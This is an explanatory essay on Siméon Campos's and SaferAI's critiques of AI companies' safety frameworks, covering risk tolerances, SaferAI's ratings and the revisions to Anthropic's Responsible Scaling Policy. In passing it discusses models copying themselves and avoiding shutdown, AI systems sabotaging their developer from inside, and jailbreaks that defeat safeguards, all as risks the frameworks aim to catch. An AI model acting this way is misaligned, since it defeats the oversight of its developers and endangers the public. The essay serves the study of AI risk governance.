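# Siméon Campos's critiques of AI companies' safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul commitments

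## What Campos says a safety framework must contain

Siméon Campos is the founder of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage the risks of their most advanced models. Since 2023 he has argued, in various forms, that the companies' safety frameworks lack parts that are essential for a nuclear operator or an aircraft maker. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or people losing control of it. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, in connection with a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish one.

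Campos no longer runs SaferAI. A Singapore government listing, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), listed him as chief executive in April 2025, but his OECD profile page, *Siméon Campos*, now lists him as founder and board member. His co-author Henry Papadatos seems to have taken over as executive director in November 2025, though the only dated evidence is a recruiting profile, Stackforce's *Henry Papadatos*. Campos is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies, and much of his approach comes from standards work. SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow's (2024) TIME article, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Campos told Chow that SaferAI's ratings fill a gap until governments make their own assessments.

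### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. The signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, of which paragraphs II and IV matter most here. In paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. In paragraph IV, they promise to keep developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model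 or system at all", wording that the UK government repeated in its press release.

This sounds close to what Campos wants, but a closing note weakens it by letting companies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company can therefore technically comply with the commitments using only a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory) and never state how much risk it accepts. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which is about keeping residual risk below the thresholds, because safeguards lower risk without usually changing the underlying model's capabilities. To judge whether residual risk is below a threshold, somebody needs a view of how much risk is too much, whether or not the company writes it down. The companies also reserved the right to change their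 approaches, provided they publicly explain why.

### The argument of October 2023

Campos made his case seven months before the Seoul commitments. In September 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out a template for what it called a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. (In 2023 people used the name for any framework of this type, though it now usually means Anthropic's.) Under the template in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would stop until the protections improve.

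Campos replied in October with a long essay, after spending some months reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months on standards committees. He defined managing a risk as demonstrating that it is below an acceptable level. By that definition, a company that can only say "we don't know" has failed to manage the risk, and the less a company understands its system, the harder it should find it to call the system safe. He then compared METR's template with ISO 31000, a generic risk-management standard. He admitted that specialists in other industries consider ISO 31000 very weak, but he found the template even weaker.

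Campos argued that the thresholds were vague and that nobody had put a number on the risk. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model at one of its danger levels could survive and copy itself in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He found the first two alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate anything below one in a thousand. The wording also protects the company after a disaster, because outsiders can't tell whether an "unlikely" event resulted from bad risk management or bad luck. He raised the same objection to a bioweapons threshold that METR had floated, which a model would cross once it let most people with a life sciences degree do the work of specialists with doctorates. He asked why the threshold was "most" and whether a tenth would be fine. Those questions can't be answered unless the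 framework states how much harm is acceptable.

He also objected that the template had no process for making the risk assessment comprehensive. Companies tested for the dangers they had thought of, but Campos pointed out that nuclear accidents tend to come from dangers people had not planned for. At Fukushima everything went wrong at once, and the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible. He reported asking forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's next danger level would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. This informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence of the actual risk, but it shows that well-informed people could read the same policy and believe it permitted an enormous risk.

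Campos's sharpest criticism was of what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer might keep scaling, even when its own policy called for a stop, if it believed that the risks from its rivals' scaling were unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other avenues, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos thought these conditions would deter very little, because a government willing to act on such a warning would already have stepped in before the company needed the clause, and because every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each say they must be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would say they must be there to keep power from concentrating.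 He wrote that the clause "is effectively killing commitments", though he credited Anthropic with adopting only a weakened version.

He liked some parts of RSPs, including the idea of requirements that a company must meet before it may continue. He also wanted to keep the capability tests, as a way of monitoring risks that a fuller assessment had already identified. His remedies included a new name, "Voluntary Safety Commitments", an opening disclaimer that such policies are not a model for legislation, and an independent panel that would publicly estimate how likely thieves were to steal a given model and what would follow if they did.

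### What the defenders said

METR, which defends RSPs, concedes on its page that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. It reworded that passage on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that the original wording would leave the opposite impression. The change went part of the way towards the disclaimer Campos had asked for.

Paul Christiano, who had supplied much of the thinking behind RSPs, made the best case for them that month, though he was not answering Campos by name. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that a public policy with concrete triggers gives outsiders something definite to attack, and that it makes later regulation easier by creating practices and experience for lawmakers to build on. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold. He also called the existing tests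 "extremely rough and preliminary", wanted them to have a clearer relationship to risk, and granted that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, added a political point. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree that certain test results would justify a pause, and such an agreement would be worth having even if the first list of conditions was poor. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

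One defender directly answered Campos, complaining that he had spent nearly all his effort on whether current RSPs were sufficient, which nobody believed. The real disagreement was over whether weak policies now lead to stronger rules later. Campos had less to offer on this question. He argued that dangerous models would arrive before regulators could revise a bad template, and that companies would lobby for the version that suited them. He knew of no industry that had tightened its own standards in as little as five years, and aviation had needed decades of crashes to do so. These are reasonable grounds for worry, but they depend on a guess about timing.

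The defenders' reply does not refute Campos's point about numbers, and one of Christiano's remarks supports it. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". That estimate is useful, but it allows for a chance of several percent that the threshold would not trigger in time. Campos wanted open discussion of whether a company may accept such a risk on everyone's behalf.

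### The standard of February 2025

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (early 2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose a full four-part procedure, borrowed largely from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

Risk identification comes first. The developer reviews the known risks in the research literature and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Then it has people, including some outsiders, probe the model without a list of expected dangers. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context windows, which let a model take in very large amounts of text at once. A developer might assume that a model could help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, and then find that a user can paste in the missing knowledge. Finally, the developer writes out, step by step, how each danger could lead to real harm. Nuclear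 engineers do this with event trees, which run forward from a fault to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes.

The second part, risk analysis and evaluation, is central to the proposal. The developer sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Campos and colleagues would rather have regulators set it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does in the United States by requiring that catastrophic aircraft failures happen less than once per billion flight hours. Since no AI regulator does this, they want companies to state their own figure, consult the public on it and justify any departure from the risk levels other industries accept. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept for now a described scenario with a probability attached.

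Engineers can't apply a risk tolerance directly in their daily work, so the developer translates it into measurable indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a stand-in for the level of risk, typically a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator (KCI) is a stand-in for how well safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month. The developer sets thresholds for both and pairs them, so that if the model reaches a KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a particular grade of security around it to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1%. If the developer can't reach the required KCI threshold, it must pause development.

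Risk treatment, the third part, means building the safeguards and then measuring both indicators throughout training and after release, with independent outsiders vetting the tests. Once a model is clearly capable of causing a catastrophe, tests of its abilities can no longer show that it is safe, and the developer needs positive evidence that it won't do harm. Campos and colleagues say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

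The last part is governance. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions, so that the person checking a release has no stake in its deadline. The board oversees management, auditors test whether the system works, and the company publishes its risks to society and reports incidents. Most of the preparation should happen before the final training run, partly because security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure is worst just before a launch.

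### Why the tolerance carries the weight

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a company's tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. Its analysts estimate that a model at the KRI threshold, released with no safeguards, would bring that chance to 1 in 1,000. The residual risk is the unprotected risk multiplied by the share that the safeguards fail to remove, and it has to come out at or below the tolerance:

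0.001 × (1 − *e*) ≤ 0.0001, so *e* ≥ 0.9

Here *e* is the fraction of the risk that the safeguards remove. The KCI must therefore show at least a tenfold reduction. If the safeguards reduce the risk only fivefold, the residual risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerance, and the company has to delay the model.

If the company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether safeguards that cut the risk fivefold are enough once its model reaches the threshold. Those safeguards are more than enough for a company that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would need no safeguards at this level. For a company that accepts only 1 in 100,000, the remaining risk is twenty times too high. Campos and colleagues say that any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. A company that publishes a capability threshold and a list of safeguards has therefore chosen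 a tolerance, intentionally or not, but outsiders can't see what it is.

SaferAI described a conversation its staff kept having when it explained its ratings. One person says a company's safeguards are too weak, because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5%. Asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, since it would be hard to get much lower and holding back has dangers too. Further tests of the model could not settle the argument, because the two disagree about how much risk to accept.

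The example also shows how easily a company could measure the wrong thing. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests would not necessarily meet the 90% requirement, because an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one request through. The KCI has to track the chance of an attack, and only a step-by-step account of how the attack would unfold can connect the filter's block rate to that chance.

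### Can anyone put numbers on this?

The obvious objection to the 1 in 1,000 figure is that it isn't based on evidence. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage because they have a finished design, know how its parts fail, and have records of pump and valve failures. Campos drew the same contrast in 2023, saying that people understand reactors well enough to show that the chance of a large catastrophe is under 1 in 100,000, but can't show this for a new language model. He meant this as a criticism of AI companies, but it also weakens the case for his own remedy.

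He answers that nuclear risk assessment also began with little data. In the 1970s severe accidents were too rare for anyone to calculate a failure rate, and scientists, industry and the public could each believe what they liked. Experts made estimates anyway. According to SaferAI, making even poor estimates forced them to publish their methods, and the outside criticism that followed improved the estimates and taught engineers a good deal about how reactors fail. For AI, Campos and colleagues propose starting with structured surveys of experts. For example, they might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points.

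This is a good argument for making and publishing risk estimates, since critics can correct a number published with its reasoning but have nothing to correct in the word "unlikely". It is a much weaker argument that the estimates can certify a model as safe. The nuclear pioneers had no record of meltdowns, but they could test a reactor's parts one at a time. A language model has no comparable list of parts, the people who misuse it adapt to its safeguards, and its successor may arrive before the experts have finished their survey. In the invented example, suppose the analysts' estimate of 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would be a modest error in this field. The required reduction could then be anywhere from a hundredfold to none, and a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to prefer the lowest risk estimate.

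Campos and colleagues concede most of this. They write in their conclusion that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also disagreed about how to set the different kinds of threshold and what a company should do when a model breaches one. As a middle course, a company can use a risk tolerance to help choose its capability thresholds, then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds, which it can measure more reliably. In practice this is close to what Campos and colleagues propose, since their most important KRI is also a model's capabilities. They differ from the companies chiefly in wanting the tolerance, and the reasoning that links it to the thresholds, written down where others can read them.

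Any company could already meet Campos's demand to state a risk tolerance and show how it arrived at its thresholds, but none can yet prove that it stays within that tolerance, as he also requires. By the logic of the 2023 essay, failing to show that a risk is acceptable counts as failing to manage it, so a company without that proof should not go ahead with a dangerous model. The 2025 paper is less strict on this point, since Campos and colleagues ask the developer for a credible plan to create methods for proving a model safe where none exist.

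## How SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks

SaferAI published its first scores on 2 October 2024. It rated six companies from 0 to 5 and reserved the label "strong" for scores above 4, as its staff explained in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. Chow reported that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and the French company Mistral AI were "very weak", and Elon Musk's xAI got 0.

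The researchers looked at how each company modelled threats, reduced risks and red-teamed its models (deliberately probed them for flaws). Campos said xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the grade. He hoped the ratings would not only fill in temporarily for government assessments but also press companies to improve their internal processes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, endorsed the ratings, saying "we can't let them grade their own homework".

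### A second round under different rules

SaferAI's second round of ratings came out in July 2025 and used 65 criteria and percentage scores, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". TIME reported that xAI had risen from 0% and Meta from 14%, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen.

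These shifts are hard to interpret because SaferAI had also changed which material it scored. In 2024 it scored everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models, but in 2025 it scored only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study that Campos co-wrote, defends the change on the grounds that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, and the reports on new models vary in depth even within one company.

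These are good reasons, but the change means a company no longer gets credit for anything it does but hasn't promised to keep doing. Anthropic described in 2022 how it let people probe its models without a fixed list of dangers, yet it scores 0% for finding unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit to doing this. Its overall score fell from 2.2 out of 5 in 2024, equivalent to 44%, to 35%. SaferAI attributed part of the difference to its more detailed method, though Anthropic had also loosened its framework. The rise in xAI's score is easier to believe, since the company had gone from publishing almost nothing to publishing a framework.

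Oddly, the new rules also give no score to a company without a framework, though in 2024 xAI got 0 for publishing almost nothing. By the study's count, Mistral is one of six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul and not published one, so it went from a rating of "very weak" to no rating.

### Twelve companies and 780 scores

SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, as they stood in October 2025, on the 65 criteria. The criteria follow the four parts of the procedure that Campos and colleagues proposed, and each part counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't address the matter, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a sketch and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower score than one that writes "we will".

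| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues agree that their criteria are aspirational, and one might object that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of an old one. They respond with a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any company has on each criterion. Such a company would have, among much else, OpenAI's board committee on safety, G42's yearly external audits, NVIDIA's emergency drills and Amazon's nearly three pages of security measures. It would score 54%, three times the median. (The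 study's conclusion gives 51%, apparently left over from an earlier draft, but the scores for the four parts average 54%.) Companies could therefore do much better by adopting provisions that others already have, although a provision that suits Amazon may not suit a small start-up.

### The missing probability

No company reaches 25% for setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI bases a fifth of this score on how the company arrived at its tolerance and the rest on stating it. The stating portion has three equally weighted steps: describing the unacceptable outcome, attaching a probability to it, and expressing both severity and probability as numbers. Meta scores highest, at 22%. It gets 75%, 10% and 0% on those steps, an average of 28%, and nothing for how it arrived at its tolerance.

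Meta earned the 75% by listing, for each kind of danger, the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The 10% was generous, since Meta had only said it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. xAI's framework quantifies severity as more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

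Neither company says how likely such a disaster would have to be for the company to hold back a model. All twelve companies score 0% on the third step, which requires numbers for both severity and probability.

The thresholds that should follow from the tolerance are also vague. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for quantifying their key risk indicators. They use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. No company scores above 10% for quantifying the safeguards of a released model, for instance by requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. Google DeepMind scores highest for connecting dangers to safeguards, at 50%, because it explains why certain abilities require certain levels of security. But no company tries to show in advance that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below a tolerance.

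Risk tolerance makes up 35% of one quarter of the overall score, or just under 9%, which is surprisingly little given how much Campos emphasizes it. Anthropic, the overall leader, scored only 7% on it, but a perfect mark would raise its overall score only from 34% to about 42%. The tolerance scores are therefore a better test of Campos's main complaint than the overall scores.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low scores have two different causes. In governance, the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees. In risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance, the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out the methods.

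Companies probably avoid stating a risk tolerance because any honest number would look terrible in the press. Missing methods don't explain the omission, or why eleven of the twelve companies score 0% on consulting anybody about their tolerance. Google DeepMind, the exception, gets 10% for mentioning outside research and industry forums.

### Thresholds that disappeared at xAI

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests, according to AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman. In August xAI published the final framework, which dropped the thresholds and a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to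 "we may notify".

Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company revises its framework without a change log or stated reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is loosening an inconvenient rule. They allow for innocent explanations: the old thresholds may have been badly set, or the company may have changed its public wording but kept its internal practice. In xAI's case, the timing makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, though the thresholds were only ever a draft. Two companies are also weak evidence of an industry-wide habit, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its February 2026 revision at length.

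xAI's overall score from SaferAI fell just two points, from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in the study, so a reader who followed only that score could easily have missed that the thresholds were gone.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scores companies on their written commitments, which they don't always keep. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Conversely, a careful company with a terse framework would score badly, and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint to TIME. According to the study, the criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of the scores as a judgement on documents, but it doesn't show that a low-scoring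 company manages its risks badly.

SaferAI also cannot tell whether a promised process is any good. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and for hiring auditors even if the auditors are incompetent. Stelling and colleagues concede this and say they would need internal documents and test data to do better.

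The scoring also takes judgement. One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published over 100,000 words of reasoning, so readers can dispute any score. For example, SaferAI gives both xAI and OpenAI 50% on pausing development. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest capability threshold, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The equal scores seem inconsistent with SaferAI's rule that "may" is worth less than "will".

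The study also gives Google DeepMind two different scores for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, 75% in the text and 50% in the table. The difference changes the company's overall score by only half a point, but Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than one point.

Unlike SaferAI, other raters put Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2025 that the institute's next index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta another D.

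Stelling and colleagues reply that the other raters also count research and model cards, so the assessments complement each other. They consider Meta's framework more definite because it includes threat scenarios and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The explanation is plausible, but it means that SaferAI's ranking reflects how firmly each company has committed itself and is little guide to which is safer.

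G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, but its ranking needs more caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as SaferAI discloses in the study's footnotes. G42 scores 90% on several criteria, including external audits and a management committee on risk, and advice from the people who wrote the criteria may well have helped. It gets only 7% for its risk tolerance, though, which counts against simple favouritism. That score may also mean that SaferAI couldn't persuade even a company it advised to state a number. SaferAI also cautions that companies like G42, which aren't building the most capable models, may find ambitious promises easy to make because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the leading five.

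Mistral raised a different objection to the Future of Life Institute's index, which is also relevant to SaferAI's criteria. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that such ratings penalise open models, because the businesses that download them decide how to deploy them and which safety controls to add. A developer indeed can't monitor or filter a model running on somebody else's computers. By Campos's standard, this is an argument for more proof of safety before release, because the developer can't take the model back afterwards.

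### Why the wording now matters in law

When Campos first criticised these documents in 2023, a company that broke its framework risked only embarrassment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can now show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar publication requirement from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

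The study expresses the hope that fines will make companies keep their promises. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. A company that writes "we will pause" could be fined if it doesn't, while writing "we may pause" carries little risk. SaferAI's scoring encourages firm wording, but the threat of fines discourages it and is probably the stronger influence. The EU approach is less prone to this problem because the Code sets out what a framework must contain.

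SaferAI doesn't appear to have published a new round of ratings in 2026, and the revised study still scores Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced. The best recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

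## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic ranked first in every round of SaferAI's scoring, but Campos and SaferAI have accused it of weakening its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone can check the accusation against the texts.

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

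### Version 2.0 and the missing pass mark

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, less than two weeks after SaferAI had given Anthropic 2.2 out of 5. SaferAI cut the grade to 1.9 and complained that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 with a 50% success rate on a list of autonomy tasks. SaferAI contrasted this with a version 2.0 threshold that a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or speed up "effective scaling" to about 1,000-fold in a year. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific with experience, and feared the looser wording would let Anthropic change the thresholds as its models improved.

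The two passages concern different capabilities. The 50% rule was a warning sign for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to gather money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The later threshold covers automating AI research, which Anthropic had mentioned in 2023 only in a speculative sketch of ASL-4. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists the research threshold as new and records in a separate entry that the replication threshold had become a "checkpoint".

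SaferAI would have had a stronger case if it had compared the 50% rule in version 1.0 with the checkpoint in version 2.0. Both concern tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Under version 1.0, if a model passed half of them, Anthropic had to pause training until its ASL-3 security was ready, unless closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. Version 2.0 drops the pass mark and sets the checkpoint at the ability to do "a wide range" of such tasks in software engineering. Reaching it triggers more testing, and Anthropic only "aims" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3.

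But the old number was also less solid than it sounds. Anthropic had listed five tasks, such as building a fake copy of its own API to steal customers' keys, and had called them examples and placeholders. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

A model could meet the "50% success rate" while failing more than nine attempts in ten. Anthropic set the threshold low to get an early warning. By October 2024, it had also replaced the placeholder tasks, so the published list no longer described the tests it used.

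The research threshold does contain a number, which is roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective computing power behind the best models. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, so two years of such growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. But this measures growth across the whole field once AI has transformed research. Anthropic could observe that growth too late or forecast it badly, and could not measure it by testing a single model.

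A bigger change in version 2.0 was to put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company must make a positive case that a model is well short of each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This is close to what Campos asked for in 2023. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case succeeds. Without a standard for passing published in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the two are being lenient.

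SaferAI similarly complained that, for safeguards, Anthropic had replaced commitments to specific measures with commitments to objectives. For ASL-3 security, version 1.0 called for indirect access to model weights (the files that contain a trained model), a strict inventory of software components, and sweeps of the premises for intrusions. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal the weights, and listed what it would have to show, including audits and an analysis of likely attackers. Many of the specific measures reappeared on a web page of plans that Anthropic labelled "non-binding", so SaferAI was right that the commitment had changed. Some specific measures remained in the policy itself, including the "mandatory external reviews" in the ASL-2 list.

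A list of measures can't show how well safeguards work, so replacing it with an objective isn't always a retreat. By Campos's standard, version 2.0 of the policy lacks a figure for how often attempts at theft or jailbreaking may succeed.

Anthropic's case for flexibility rested on its first year under the policy. The company admitted several lapses in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety buffer, which was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the danger level. Anthropic judged that the lapses had caused minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It also argued that fixed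 tests can miss new dangers, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

The argument about tests is convincing, since Anthropic had good reason to replace five placeholder tasks with better ones. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. That argument is weaker, because a company that can't tell how close it is to a threshold has a reason to keep a larger margin.

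### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Anthropic loosened another commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, but it now called this needlessly complex. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, days before the release of Claude 4, and changed who counts as a threat under the ASL-3 security standard.

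Until version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded "sophisticated" insiders as well. The footnote defines these terms by access, although the words suggest a difference in skill. Basic insiders have no access to the systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have standing access or can request temporary access, so the standard stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model.

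Anthropic gave two reasons. The biological and chemical attacks it feared at this level would require many people to have an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to give them one. The few employees who could steal a model therefore added little to the risk. The other danger, from models that automate research, involved AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

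The first reason is incomplete, because one thief could post the weights online and give everybody an unguarded copy. Anthropic couldn't undo that the way it can patch a jailbreak. Theft may still be much less likely than a jailbreak, as Anthropic believes, but the company published no estimate for either, so outsiders can't check whether the exclusion is negligible.

Campos called the change "very bad process". His objection is to the timing, and it holds even if Anthropic was right about the risk, because narrowing a standard just before a major release invites the suspicion that the company couldn't meet the old one. Anthropic did follow its own procedure for changes by publishing the new text and explaining it in the changelog, whereas xAI did less when its thresholds disappeared. But Anthropic understated the change by calling it a "minor revision, amending a footnote".

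### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, withdrawing its earlier promise to hold back any model whose safeguards didn't keep risk at an acceptable level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund described their first reaction as "rather negative", though they found that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards.

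The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. In 2024 Anthropic expected to require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing such a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, instead recommends that level of security to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment.

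Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

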